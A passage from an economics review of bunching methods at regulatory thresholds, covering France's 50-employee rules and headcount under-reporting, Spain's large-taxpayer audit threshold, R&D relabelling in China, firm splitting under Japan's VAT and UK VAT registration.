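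Their last remedy, a censored quantile regression, also uses personal characteristics but assumes less about the distribution, because the economist specifies only how one point in it, such as the median, varies with those characteristics.

The choice of method matters for some groups. Among married, self-employed Americans at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, Saez's straight-line method gives an elasticity of 0.77 and the Tobit gives 0.55, while a cautious limit on the slope gives a lower bound of 0.48. In a standard model of taxation, the best top tax rate would be 37% if the elasticity were 0.77 and 48% if it were 0.48. For unmarried self-employed people, the methods roughly agree. Bertanha and colleagues recommend running all of them, since no data can show which assumption is true. Agreement between the methods is reassuring, but they could all be wrong about the same unobserved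 part of the distribution.

### What a notch adds

A notch gives economists more information, because firms that cross it go straight to their preferred sizes and leave a gap just above the threshold. Bertanha and colleagues prove that the upper end of such a gap identifies the elasticity whatever the distribution of preferences, without using the number of firms bunched at the threshold.

Their proof requires that everyone has the same elasticity and can adjust exactly. Blomquist and colleagues accept the result but doubt its practical value, because real data generally have no empty gap. Data from Pakistan's tax notches support their doubt, since many people stayed in the ranges that nobody should have chosen.

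Bertanha and colleagues assume that the economist knows the cost of crossing the threshold, as is normal with a tax. When the cost of crossing a compliance threshold is unknown, even a perfectly clean gap is not enough to estimate it, because the gap's width also depends on how fast returns diminish. In the worked model, a gap that ends at 1.5 times the threshold implies a cost of about 5% of spending if value rises with the square root of the input, 2.4% if it rises with the input to the power 0.75, and 7.8% if the power is 0.25. An economist would need outside evidence on either the cost or the returns to estimate the other.

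### Why piles spread out

Anagol and colleagues use the shape of the pile as well as its size. In their model, each person chooses from a random set of incomes, such as those from the jobs or extra shifts on offer, and the "lumpiness" parameter is the average distance between neighbouring options. At zero lumpiness, everyone gets exactly the income they want and the pile is a single spike. More lumpiness spreads the same number of people over a wider range, whereas a higher elasticity adds people to the pile, so an economist can estimate both from one chart.

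The model also explains why some people remain just above a notch. Their next option below the threshold may be so much lower that they are better off staying. Kleven and Waseem instead treated a fixed share of people as unable to respond.

Anagol and colleagues compared their method with the standard one on 1,000 simulated sets of tax records, each with 100,000 taxpayers and a true elasticity of 0.3. The standard estimates averaged 0.243, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value less than 10% of the time. These estimates were too low because some bunchers landed outside the excluded window. The standard method treats them as part of the undisturbed distribution, which raises the fitted curve and reduces the estimated bunching. The new method's estimates averaged 0.307, and its intervals contained the true value 95.3% of the time. However, Anagol and colleagues generated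 the data from their own model of frictions, which gave their method an advantage.

In South African tax records, the new method gave elasticities of 0.2 to 0.5 for small businesses at the middle and upper tax kinks, about twice the standard estimates. At the lowest kink, where businesses start to owe tax, the bunching was lopsided, with a drop just above the threshold, as if the businesses faced a notch. They may have disliked the hassle of making a payment, or wrongly believed that the new rate applied to all their income. The pattern was weaker among firms that paid a tax adviser.

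Anagol and colleagues can estimate the size of such a hidden cost from how lopsided the bunching is, whereas the standard method requires knowing it in advance. This makes their method attractive for compliance thresholds. But they still assume that people's underlying earning ability follows a polynomial, so the objection about the unseen distribution applies to their method too.

### Following firms over time

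Most bunching studies analyze each year's records separately, although a firm's size this year depends heavily on its size last year. A firm that stopped growing at the threshold last year may still be there because it has not yet grown again, and an economist who counts it would mistake an old response for a new one. In *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, Marx (2024) counted 73 bunching papers in leading journals and found that more than half studied a threshold that stayed at the same level for years, which lets old responses build up.

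Marx used American household incomes to simulate the problem. Households bunched below a notch at $40,000 in one year, and Marx removed the notch the next year, so the true response in the second year was zero. When each household's income grew from what it had actually earned the year before, the standard estimate based on missing mass still averaged $879. It was statistically significant in 36% of samples instead of the expected 5%.

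Marx's solution is to follow the same firms and compare their growth. Suppose one group of firms starts the year 10% below a threshold and another starts 30% below it. If the two groups normally have similar growth rates, the threshold should make growth of slightly more than 10% less common in the first group but not in the second. Each group then provides a counterfactual for the other. In the simulations, this removed nearly all the bias. It worked less well in one test where the spread of growth rates changed sharply with starting income, giving false positives in 17% to 20% of samples.

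American charities could file a simplified annual return if their receipts were below $100,000 and their assets were also small. The standard method estimated that the average buncher had cut its reported receipts by $753, but following charities over time reduced the estimate to $403. Of the charities that would have moved from below the threshold to just above it, about 2.6% stayed below and 8% disappeared from the records, most likely because they filed late or not at all. These disappearances lowered the fitted curve on both sides of the threshold, which made the bunching look larger than it was. They also undermine the usual assumption that the excess mass below the threshold equals the missing mass above it.

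Charities approaching the threshold were 5.3 percentage points less likely than expected to have grown past it in the first year, and 1.2 to 2.2 points less likely in each of the next eleven years. A one-off misstatement or a delayed donation would not easily explain the part of the response that lasted.

The standard method overstated the response of charities, but Anagol and colleagues' simulations suggest that it understates responses when bunching is spread out. Economists therefore cannot correct published estimates by assuming that they always err in the same direction.

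### Round numbers and shared thresholds

People favour round and convenient figures even when no rule gives them a reason to. In the American survey data used in *Hours Worked and the U.S. Distribution of Real Annual Earnings 1976-2019* (2020), many workers report exactly 2,080 hours a year, probably because 40 hours a week for 52 weeks is an easy answer. Depending on how a rule is worded, this habit can create false bunching or hide real bunching. If a duty applies to firms with more than 100 employees, firms that round to 100 look like bunchers. If it applies to firms with 100 or more, the same firms appear to be covered by the duty and fill in part of the gap that real bunching leaves.

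Subtracting the usual amount of rounding only partly solves the problem. In *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs*, Huang (2026) simulated samples of 5,000 people in which an average of about 527 were at a kink, but only 27 of them were there because of the tax. The number there for other reasons varies by about 21 from sample to sample by chance, which is nearly as large as the 27 who responded to the tax. A large pile can therefore contain very little information about behaviour. The economist also needs a good estimate of the usual rounding, and other round numbers may not provide one because they may not be equally popular.

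When several rules start at the same threshold, a bunching estimate measures their combined effect. This would happen at 10^26 operations, where three American state laws start to apply. The same problem arose with Finland's value-added tax, where most of the apparent response to the tax turned out to be a response to the paperwork.

Rules with different thresholds can also interfere with each other. Bertanha and colleagues give the example of Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. Losing eligibility costs so much that some people who would otherwise earn well above the limit keep their income at it, which leaves a gap in the range of incomes above the limit. If the next tax kink falls in that gap, an economist who studied only the kink would misjudge how people respond to it. Economists can usually separate the effects of two rules only if the rules start on different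 dates or cover different firms.

### A checklist for a credible estimate

- Many observations near the threshold. If a sample should contain two bunchers on average, it has about a 14% chance of containing none, and the conventional formula then gives a response of zero with no margin of error. In Huang's simulations of such samples, 95% confidence intervals contained the true elasticity only about 86% of the time. When the expected number of bunchers was 0.2, they did so less than 20% of the time. Huang's own intervals are reliable but wide. With about 36 bunchers in a sample of 1,000, they covered on average three-quarters of the range of elasticities under consideration. With about 717 in a sample of 20,000, they covered a fifth. Larger samples do not solve the problem of the hidden distribution, and Huang constructs two populations with different elasticities whose observed distributions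 are identical.

- An accurately measured running variable. The records should contain the same quantity that the rule uses, for the same period, and should cover firms on both sides of the threshold. Measurement errors spread out the pile and move firms across the line. When firms report the figure themselves, an economist needs a second source with no stake in the threshold, such as the employers' wage reports in Pakistan, to tell a real response from a reporting response.

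- A smooth counterfactual. The estimate should change little when the economist uses a different window or curve, and the method should find nothing at placebo thresholds where no rule begins. Marx also recommends testing whether the excess and missing mass are equal, and checking whether the pile grows from year to year. Huang advises choosing the comparison range before looking at the results.

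- A date before which the rule did not exist. In a longer working paper with the same title, Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017) show that two different tax schedules can identify the elasticity if preferences stay the same and some people face different rates under each. They need the whole distribution of incomes for this, since the piles alone are still not enough. *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching* (2024) combines a change in policy with a placebo group to estimate the shape of the hidden distribution. Comparisons over time are weaker if firms knew about the rule in advance and adjusted early, or if the distribution was already shifting for other reasons, as it does in a fast-growing industry.

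## Employment records: France's fifty-employee rules

France's rules for firms with 50 employees meet many of the requirements for a credible bunching estimate. The records cover nearly every firm, two official sources count the same employees separately, and a 2019 law changed how the threshold works. But the two sources give conflicting evidence on whether firms bunch at all, and economists' estimates of what the rules cost still differ widely.

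### What begins at fifty

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, list eight main duties that began at 50 employees in the years they studied. Five of them are below, with the tests taken from the legal details in the paper's online appendix.

| Duty | How long the firm must have had 50 employees |
|---|---|
| Set up and fund a works council (a body of elected employee representatives) | 12 months in the past three years |
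| Set up a health and safety committee | 12 months in the past three years |
| Accept a union representative if workers ask for one | 12 consecutive months in the past three years |
| Set up a profit-sharing scheme | 6 months of the accounting year |
| Follow a "social plan", overseen by the Labour Ministry, when dismissing ten or more workers | On the date of the dismissals |

The firm also had to report its employment contracts to the ministry every month, formally assess workers over 45, and accept greater liability for workplace accidents.

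The law and the tax return use different employee counts, as Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) explain in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*. For the works council and profit sharing, the Labour Code uses full-time equivalents. A half-time worker counts as half, and apprentices don't count. The tax return uses the average number of people employed on the last day of each quarter.

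In 2018, 1,213 firms declared 49 employees in their tax returns and only 537 declared 50, according to *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l'approche des seuils d'effectif* (Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah, 2025), a study for France Stratégie, the French government's policy institute.

### Estimating the cost from firm sizes

Garicano and colleagues used tax records of all French firms from 1995 to 2007, about 2.2 million firms a year. Their main estimates are for roughly 200,000 manufacturing firms in 2000.

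They started from the economist Robert Lucas's 1978 model, in which people differ in managerial ability. The most able become managers and the rest work for them. A manager of ability α who employs n workers produces αn^θ, where θ is less than 1 because each manager has limited attention to spread over a growing staff. Below the threshold, the manager pays wn in wages. Above it, the rules raise the cost to τwn + F, where τ raises the cost of each worker, like a payroll tax, and F is a fixed cost.

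A manager above the threshold prefers the size

n = (θα/τw)^(1/(1−θ)).

Garicano and colleagues set θ at 0.8, based on earlier research, which makes the exponent 5. A 2.3% rise in the cost of labour then reduces a firm's preferred size by about 11% if wages don't change.

To separate the two costs, they relied on the power law that firm sizes follow in many countries, where the number of firms plotted against firm size on logarithmic axes forms a downward-sloping straight line. In this model, a fixed cost creates a pile of firms below 50 employees and a gap above it, but does not lower the line beyond the gap. A cost per worker makes every firm above the threshold smaller, which lowers the whole line beyond the gap. The size of that drop identifies τ.

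Garicano and colleagues estimated a per-worker cost equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. In their model, this leaves about 9% fewer firms at each size beyond the gap, which ended at about 59 employees. They also estimated a negative fixed cost, −0.94 of one worker's annual wage, and suggest that the records firms must keep for the ministry also help them manage their staff. Crossing the threshold still costs money because the per-worker cost applies to all 50 employees at once. The net cost is about a fifth of one worker's annual wage at 50 employees and grows by 2.3% of a wage with each further hire.

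The 2.3% estimate depends on θ, which sets how quickly returns diminish. The estimate is 5.9% with θ at 0.5 and 0.7% with θ at 0.9. It also varies by industry, from 0.8% in business services to 3.5% in transport.

### Who gains and who loses

The rules reduce large firms' demand for workers, so wages fall. Firms with fewer than 50 employees benefit because they pay the lower wages without the extra duties. Garicano and colleagues estimate that the rules reduce GDP by 1.3% if wages adjust freely, and by 3.4% with the partly rigid wages they consider realistic for France.

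| | Flexible wages | Partly rigid wages |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, as a share of GDP | 1.3% | 3.4% |
| Change in size of small firms | +9% | about +6% |
| Change in size of large firms | −2.5% | about −5% |
| Jobs | Almost no change overall | About 140,000 fewer |

Workers lose most in both cases, and large firms lose to a lesser extent.

Nearly all of the 1.3% is the cost of compliance. Having too many workers in small firms and too few in large ones accounts for only 0.02% of GDP. Garicano and colleagues count compliance as waste because pay does not drop at 50 employees. They reason that workers who valued a works council or a safety committee would accept slightly lower pay to have one. They acknowledge that the duties might have wider benefits, such as fewer accidents for the public health system to pay for.

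The larger figure also depends on how rigid wages are. In the main estimate, wages fall by 70% of what full adjustment would require. Garicano and colleagues chose 70% to match the difference in structural unemployment between France (8.3%) and the United States (5.7%). In their model, unemployment arises only from the combination of the rules and rigid wages, so this choice in effect attributes the whole difference to the rules. That seems implausible, since the two labour markets differ in many other ways. However, two other methods, one based on the effects of the minimum wage and one on the finance ministry's economic model, implied slightly more rigid wages and gave losses of 3.7% and 4.0%.

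### One-off or recurring costs

Gourio and Roys (2012), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, give more weight to the first time a firm crosses the threshold. In their model, a firm pays a one-off cost when it first reaches 50 employees, plus a payroll tax in each period it stays above the threshold. They estimated both by finding the values that best reproduce the drop in the number of firms at 50 employees.

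Under French law, organising the first works council election and negotiating a profit-sharing agreement are mostly one-off tasks, but firms must fund the council's budget and pay for its members' hours every year.

One-off and recurring costs deter different firms. Suppose crossing the threshold costs €20,000 once. A firm that expects to stay above 50 workers for ten years can spread this out at €2,000 a year, but a firm that needs 52 workers for a single large order must cover the whole €20,000 from that order. A recurring cost of €2,000 a year would hardly deter either firm. Once a firm has paid a one-off cost, it has no further reason to avoid the threshold, even if it later shrinks and grows again.

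Firms' growth paths can therefore help distinguish the two. In the tax records, about 12% of firms with exactly 49 employees declared the same number the next year, compared with 4% of those with 47 and 2% of those with 52. Garicano and colleagues found a similar spike at 49 among firms that had already had 50 or more employees at some point in the previous five years. These firms should already have paid any one-off cost, so such a cost cannot be the whole explanation. The finding does not rule out Gourio and Roys's model, which also includes a recurring payroll tax.

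The lower line above the threshold is weaker evidence for a recurring cost than it seems. Garicano and colleagues' main model is static: each firm chooses its size once, so only a cost per worker can reduce the number of firms at every larger size. But Jysmä and colleagues' study of the Finnish payroll tax found a shortfall of firms far above the threshold, because firms that delay crossing never reach those sizes. A one-off cost at 50 employees could cause the same shortfall, and a researcher using the static model would mistake it for a tax on every worker.

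The growth-path evidence has another weakness, which is that it comes from headcounts that employers declared themselves.

### Declared headcounts and payroll records

French employers must also report every employee individually to the social security system, which uses the data to calculate pensions and other benefits. This payroll data is much harder to falsify, because an employee left out of it would lose benefits. Askenazy and colleagues recalculated each firm's headcount for 2002 to 2015 from these records, using the tax return's definition of headcount and the firm's accounting year. The peak at 49 disappeared in the recalculated figures.

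About half of firms well below the 50-employee threshold declared fewer employees than their payroll showed, even though they had no reason to misstate their headcount. They may have forgotten to count trainees or kept poor track of quarterly numbers. Near the threshold, the share that under-declared rose to about 70%.

The size of the understatement shows that much of it was deliberate. Firms with 50 employees on the payroll were much more likely than other firms to declare exactly one too few, and firms with 51 were much more likely to declare exactly two too few, which brought the declared total to 49 in both cases. The same pattern continued for firms more than 20 employees over the threshold.

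Askenazy and colleagues also considered whether the tax returns might be right and the payroll figures wrong. Random errors in the payroll data would make some firms that really had 49 employees appear to have understated their size by one and others appear to have overstated it by one, but the data showed spikes only for understatements.

An employer risks very little by misreporting its headcount. The tax authority generally does not use the headcount to calculate tax and does not check it. A local business tax introduced in 2010 does use a headcount, but the fine is only €200 for each worker left out. Labour inspectors look for workers missing from the payroll, but Askenazy and colleagues found no sign in the inspectorate's reports that inspectors verified firm sizes.

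A low declared headcount can also help a firm avoid demands for a works council. Companies file this number with the commercial courts, where anyone can read it, and in practice it seems to determine whether anyone demands a council. Unions and employees cannot calculate the legal headcount because they have no access to data such as part-time workers' hours. The only outsider with full access was an auditor appointed by the works council, and a firm that had avoided setting up a council had no such auditor.

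Data on works councils support this explanation. Among firms with a single site, the share with a works council the following year jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared headcount reached 50. The share did not jump when the full-time equivalent headcount from the payroll reached 50, although the law uses that figure. More than half of the firms with about 70 full-time equivalents had not reported a works council election. Profit sharing followed the same pattern.

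A French court case shows how hard the rule was to enforce. A company did not set up profit sharing in 2005, saying it had fewer than 50 employees. Its works council, created later, appointed an auditor in 2009, and the auditor disagreed. The two sides' figures for November 2004 were 50.31 and 49.98 employees, and the other disputed months were almost as close. France's highest civil court decided for the workers in 2017.

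Most of the bunching at 49 employees thus comes from firms underreporting their headcount, but this still left many workers without the representation or profit share they were legally entitled to.

### What the original estimates can still support

Garicano and colleagues do not seem to have replied directly to this critique, which came after their paper, but they had already addressed parts of it there. They doubted that employers could hide workers, who have contracts and pension rights, and noted that the state employed 2,190 inspectors in 2009, about one for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. Later evidence largely rebuts this argument, because employers could register every worker with social security and write a lower number on the tax return, without hiding anyone from the inspectors.

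They also pointed to changes that employers had no reason to misreport. Investment per worker rose just below the threshold, and annual hours per worker rose by about 3.6%, which suggested that firms were buying machines and using overtime instead of hiring. Measured productivity also peaked there. But underreporting headcount inflates investment and output per worker, so misreporting could produce some of these patterns. When Askenazy and colleagues measured labour from payroll records, they found no jump in productivity at 50.

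Their best defence is in the online appendix, where they repeated the estimate with two payroll measures of employment. Fewer firms bunched at 49 employees and the estimated fixed cost changed, but the cost per worker hardly moved, because it is estimated from the downward shift in the firm-size distribution above the threshold, not from the bunching. The 2.3% is therefore less vulnerable to misreporting than the chart of firms at 49 and 50 suggests. The estimate still depends on two assumptions, that firm sizes follow the power law on both sides of the threshold and that a recurring cost causes the drop.

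Mikayelyan and colleagues reached a middle position using payroll records for 2015 to 2022. They found no marked bunching just below 50 in any payroll measure. But when they fitted a straight line to the logarithmic chart for firms with 12 to 150 full-time equivalents, excluding those with 30 to 70, they found on average about 4,370 more firms with 30 to 49 than the line predicted. If all of these firms had crossed the threshold, France would have had 15% more firms with at least 50 employees in 2018.

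Firms in this range also grew a little less than expected. The table shows the share of firms that reached the next multiple of ten within three years.

| Starting size | 2015–2018 | 2019–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 26 to 29 | 40% | 44% |
| 36 to 39 | 40% | 47% |
| 46 to 49 | 39% | 47% |
| 56 to 59 | 48% | 51% |
| 66 to 69 | 46% | 55% |

Larger firms are usually more likely to add a few employees, but in the earlier period the likelihood fell slightly, from 40% in the first group to 39% in the third. Even so, 39% of firms with 46 to 49 employees reached 50 within three years, so the threshold is far from an absolute barrier.

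A firm avoiding a simple notch has no reason to stop at 35 employees, so the excess that far below the threshold needs another explanation. Firms that stopped at 49 might later lose a few workers, which would spread the excess over smaller sizes. The straight line may also fit badly for unrelated reasons, as Mikayelyan and colleagues acknowledge. If there are fewer firms at every size above 50, as Garicano and colleagues argue, a single line fitted to both sides would be too low just below the threshold. The number of firms there would then look excessive, and the two studies may partly be measuring the same distortion.

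Mikayelyan and colleagues looked for three ways firms might grow without crossing the threshold: joining or forming a group of companies, replacing workers with equipment, and using trainees and apprentices. Firms near 50 employees were not unusually likely to do any of these. The researchers had no suitable data on subcontracting.

### How costly is crossing?

Askenazy and colleagues found from payroll records that firms declaring 49 employees added about as many workers over the next year as firms declaring slightly more than 50. Firms that understated their size to stay below 50 had grown faster than other firms beforehand and grew at a similar rate to them afterwards. After ten years, they were almost as likely as the others to declare 50 or more. This suggests that understatement mostly delays compliance by some years, but it does not prove the threshold is harmless, because the two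 groups had such different histories.

The firms that understated their size were also more likely than the others to be reaching 50 employees for the first time. This fits Gourio and Roys's emphasis on the first crossing, since a firm that already has a works council gains less by understating its size.

Firms that declared 50 or more employees earned about €1,100 less profit per employee than those that declared 40 to 49, or about €55,000 for a firm of 50. Askenazy and colleagues attribute about €40,000 of this to works councils and profit sharing. Their total appears too high because it includes a council budget of €29,000, described as 0.2% of the wage bill, while 0.2% of the wages of 50 employees would be about €2,900. With that figure, the two duties explain about €30,000. Firms also chose how many employees to declare, so part of the difference in profit may have other causes.

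About €20,000 of the cost is profit sharing, which moves money from owners to workers. The estimate of 3.4% of GDP wrongly includes this transfer as a loss to the economy. Askenazy and colleagues also object to inferring a firm's costs from its manager's behaviour. A manager may avoid the threshold because they dislike sharing authority with a works council, even if the council would do the firm no harm.

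The evidence therefore supports a real but probably modest effect on firm size. The estimated loss of 3.4% of GDP looks too high because the estimate assumes that firms above the threshold comply, treats transfers to workers as waste, and relies on a doubtful account of French unemployment. Askenazy and colleagues do not offer their own estimate.

### Innovation near the threshold

A firm that avoids growing also has less reason to develop new products. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen argue in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023) that this makes the rules more costly than studies of firm size alone imply.

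In Aghion and colleagues' model, a firm owns product lines, and each successful innovation adds one. Employment grows with the number of lines, and once the firm reaches the threshold, the rules act as a tax on all its profits. With their values, 50 employees correspond to about 14 lines and the tax is 2.6%. A firm with 13 lines that adds another gains the profit from one line but loses 2.6% of the profit from all 14, which cancels more than a third of the gain. Given the model's research costs, such a firm would innovate at only about 40% of the rate it would choose without the threshold. A firm already above 50 employees loses only 2.6% of the profit from each new line, so its rate would fall by about 5%.

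Aghion and colleagues tested this on 182,347 French firms between 1994 and 2007 that had 10 to 100 employees when they entered the sample. The share of firms with at least one patent rose steadily with size, dropped suddenly just below 50 employees, and rose more slowly above the threshold.

Firms with just under 50 employees may differ from others in ways unrelated to the rules, so Aghion and colleagues also studied how firms responded to new demand. They calculated how much each firm's export markets had grown, based on the products it initially exported and the countries it sold them to. Growing markets generally led firms to patent more, but the response was much weaker among firms just below the threshold. This is better evidence because it compares how firms reacted to outside events.

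They estimate that the rules reduce economy-wide innovation by 5.7%, which is equivalent to cutting annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The resulting welfare loss is equivalent to at least 2.2% of consumption.

The effect depends on the kind of innovation. A small improvement might take a firm from 48 employees to 52, where the extra duties could cost more than the improvement earns. A breakthrough might take it to 150, where the duties would be minor compared with the gain. Aghion and colleagues identified radical patents by how often later patents cited them and, separately, by how new their wording was. By both measures, the rules reduced only incremental patents, and they also shifted innovation towards labour-saving automation.

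Aghion and colleagues used the headcounts declared in tax returns, so some firms that reported 49 employees actually had more. Larger firms patent more, so misreporting alone should have made the dip below 50 smaller. The dip could still reflect differences between firms that misreport and those that do not. Only 4,084 firms in the sample filed any patents, so the evidence near the threshold also comes from few firms.

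The 5.7% estimate for the whole economy is less secure than the dip. Most of it comes from firms already above the threshold, where Aghion and colleagues model the slower rise in patenting as the effect of a tax. Large firms might patent less for their size for other reasons, so they also looked at British and American firms, which face no comparable increase in labour rules at 50 employees. The slope did not seem to flatten among those firms.

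### The five-year rule

France changed its employee thresholds through the PACTE law on business growth, enacted on 22 May 2019. From January 2020, the law grouped many of them at 11, 50 and 250 employees. A firm now counts as crossing a threshold only after five consecutive years at or above it, and one full calendar year below it ends the duties and restarts the count.

The five-year delay helps some firms much more than others. A firm certain to stay above 50 employees only postpones its costs. If the duties cost the same every year indefinitely, the delay reduces their present value by about 22% at a 5% interest rate. A firm whose size fluctuates may never have to comply. If it has a one-in-five chance of falling below the threshold each year, its chance of staying above for five years in a row is about 33%. The rule also gives a firm in its fifth year above the threshold a new reason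 to shrink.

PACTE based most thresholds on the social security headcount, which the state has calculated for firms since 2018. But the older Labour Code count still applied to the works council and the union representative, both of which employers had good reason to care about.

The France Stratégie study, part of the official evaluation of PACTE, uses data up to 2022. It finds that the drop in the number of firms at 50 employees has become smaller in tax returns. In 2017, 38 firms declared 50 or 51 employees for every 100 that declared 48 or 49. That figure rose to 45 in 2019 and 52 in 2022. Because the rise began before the law took effect, PACTE cannot explain all of it. Mikayelyan and colleagues suggest that managers may now worry less about the threshold, or that receiving an official headcount each year has made their own declarations more accurate.

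The payroll records show no clear change. The estimated excess of firms with 30 to 49 employees was 4,552 in 2019, fell to 3,649 in 2020 during the pandemic, and rose to 4,792 in 2022. Firms near the threshold grew faster after 2020, but so did firms far from it. Mikayelyan and colleagues think the strong job market is the most likely reason.

If the duties had been deterring many firms from growing to 50 employees, the reform should have had some effect by 2022, because it gave any firm that crossed the threshold afterward several years of relief from the duties it covered. But a firm that first reached 50 employees in 2020 could not complete five years at or above that level until the end of 2024, so the evaluation cannot show whether firms cut jobs in the fifth year to restart the count.

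## Tax, securities and merger records: thresholds in revenue, research spending and value

French employers could understate their headcount because almost nobody compared it with the payroll. Revenue should be harder to understate, since customers and banks keep their own records of a firm's sales, but firms bunch at revenue thresholds too. In 1995 Spain's tax authority set up a Large Taxpayers Unit to monitor firms with more than €6 million in annual operating revenue. Firms on both sides of the threshold face the same tax schedule and submit the same information, but the unit has more auditors per firm, and they are better qualified and more experienced.

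Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, found that many firms reported revenue just below €6 million. They used 285,570 sets of annual accounts from 1995 to 2007 with revenue between €3 million and €9 million. In a 2015 draft, they estimated that firms in the affected range, which ended at about €6.5 million, reported on average €94,000 (1.6%) less revenue than they would have without the threshold. That average includes many firms that did not respond to the threshold. The number of firms between €6 million and €6.1 million was still about two-thirds of what the fitted curve predicted. Among firms that did respond, the reduction was between €276,000 and €520,000.

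This correction for unresponsive firms is less reliable than the one for Pakistan's income tax, because closer monitoring costs some firms more than others. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez had to assume that no firm free to adjust would choose to be in the first €100,000 above the threshold.

### Hidden sales or lower sales

A firm can report revenue below €6 million because it sold less (a real response) or because it left some sales out of its books (a reporting response). The revenue figure looks the same either way, so Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez looked at how much firms spent on materials and wages for each euro of reported revenue.

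A hypothetical firm sells goods for €6.3 million and spends €4.7 million on materials, or 75% of its sales. If it hides €400,000 of sales, it reports €5.9 million, and materials come to 80% of reported revenue. If it had really sold less, it would also have bought less material. In the economists' model, real cuts in sales would even lower the average ratio of materials to sales just below the threshold, because the firms that move down from above it are more productive and need fewer inputs for the same sales.

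Hiding sales would raise the wage ratio in the same way. However, a firm that hides sales may also pay some wages off the books to avoid payroll tax and overstate its purchases to reduce other taxes. Each behaviour would change the two ratios differently at the threshold.

| What bunching firms do | Materials as a share of revenue, on crossing the threshold | Wages as a share of revenue, on crossing the threshold |
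|---|---|---|
| Sell less | Rises | Rises |
| Hide sales only | Falls | Falls |
| Hide sales and wages, and overstate materials | Falls | Rises |
| Pattern in the Spanish accounts | Falls from almost 80% to 78% | Rises from 10% to 11% |

The accounts fit the third kind of behaviour, so it is very unlikely that firms responded only by selling less. They do not show how much of the €94,000 was hidden revenue, because some firms may have turned work away while others hid revenue.

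Firms with few employees do not seem to have bunched more than others. In the study's online appendix (2017), Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez estimated an average response of €126,000 for firms with fewer than ten employees and €138,000 for those with 39 or more. If the smaller workforces had bunched more, that could have explained why wages were a smaller share of revenue just below the threshold, even if no firm paid wages off the books.

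Taxable profit averaged about 5% of revenue for firms below the €6 million threshold and 6% for firms above it. The gap was about the same for firms far from the threshold, which had no reason to bunch. Under-reporting therefore seems to be common among firms that the unit does not monitor, and firms that bunch may mainly be trying to continue under-reporting.

### Research spending in China

In China, firms that spend a large enough share of their sales on research and development (R&D) can qualify for a corporate tax rate of 15% instead of 25%. After a 2008 reform, the required share was 6% for firms with small sales, 4% for medium ones and 3% for large ones. The lower rate gives firms a reason to move up to the threshold, so the excess mass is above it and the missing mass is below.

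Suppose a firm has to spend 4 million yuan on R&D to qualify for a tax break, but spends 3 million and makes a profit of 10 million. Reaching the threshold would save it about 1 million yuan. It could get there by hiring more researchers or by reclassifying 1 million yuan of ordinary office costs as R&D.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, used two kinds of evidence to distinguish real increases in research from relabelled office costs. The first is reported administrative spending, which falls when a firm relabels office costs as R&D but has no reason to fall when a firm does more research. In a 2017 summary of the project, Chen and colleagues describe signs of this relabelling. The second is productivity, since genuine research should make a firm more productive later, unlike relabelling.

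They then used the tax records to estimate a model in which firms choose how much to research and how much to relabel. They estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported R&D and that doubling genuine R&D would raise productivity by 9%, though both figures depend on the model. Firms could also have relabelled non-administrative costs, such as production wages, and the administrative accounts would not show this.

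Much more of the response appears to be real in China than in Spain. This is plausible because genuine research earns a firm some return, while a Spanish firm that turns customers away gains nothing except less attention from auditors. Firms may well do at least some of the useful work needed to reach a threshold, but they have more reason to change only the figures when staying below one would mean giving up profitable business.

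### Splitting a firm in two

A firm can also get below a threshold by dividing itself into several companies, without hiding anything or selling less. When Japan introduced a value-added tax (VAT) in 1989, it gave preferential treatment to companies below a sales threshold. Onji (2009), in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, compared the sizes of Japanese corporations before and after the tax began and found a new cluster just below the threshold. Onji attributes the cluster to large firms that set up parts of their business as separate companies to "masquerade" as small ones.

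In an earlier draft, Onji found that this behaviour was widespread and began soon after the tax was introduced, but accounted for only 3.4% of the revenue the government lost through the preferential treatment. Many firms can therefore respond without costing the government much, if the rule gives far more to firms that would be small anyway.

Splitting a company falls between a reporting response and a real one. The owners create new companies with separate books, but the business may carry on as before. Splitting also biases the usual bunching estimate, which assumes that the excess mass below the threshold equals the missing mass above it. If the threshold is 500 and a company with sales of 900 becomes two with sales of 450, the distribution gains two companies below the threshold and loses one far above it. The excess mass is then larger than the missing mass, and the missing company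 may be outside the estimation window. An economist who assumes the two are equal would wrongly conclude that companies slightly above 500 had held back their sales.

Whether splitting works depends on how the rule defines a firm. Spain's €6 million threshold applies to each legal entity, or to a group that files a joint tax return, which requires the parent to own at least 75% of each subsidiary. A group that files separate returns can therefore keep many companies out of the unit, as long as each is below €6 million. The Spanish tax agency has documented firms dividing their activity this way, which could be one reason the bunching is spread over a range below €6 million. California's $500 million threshold for AI developers counts affiliates' revenue, so a developer could not avoid it by moving sales to a subsidiary.

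### Which firms respond

British companies must register for VAT if their annual turnover is above a threshold, which was £85,000 when Liu, Lockwood and colleagues published *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching* (2021). A registered company must charge VAT on its sales and pass it to the government, but it can also reclaim the VAT on its purchases. Liu and colleagues linked the VAT and corporation tax records of almost a million companies from 2004 to 2015, giving over 3.4 million yearly observations. Turnover bunched clearly below the threshold, yet on average 43% of the companies below it had registered voluntarily.

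For example, a hypothetical hair salon takes £84,000 a year from the public and spends £12,000 on supplies, including £2,000 of VAT. If it registers for VAT and cannot raise its prices, it owes £14,000 on its sales and reclaims £2,000, so it loses £12,000 a year. A design studio with the same figures sells only to VAT-registered businesses. If it registers, its customers reclaim the VAT it adds to its invoices. The studio also reclaims the £2,000 on its own supplies, so it is £2,000 better off before the cost of the paperwork.

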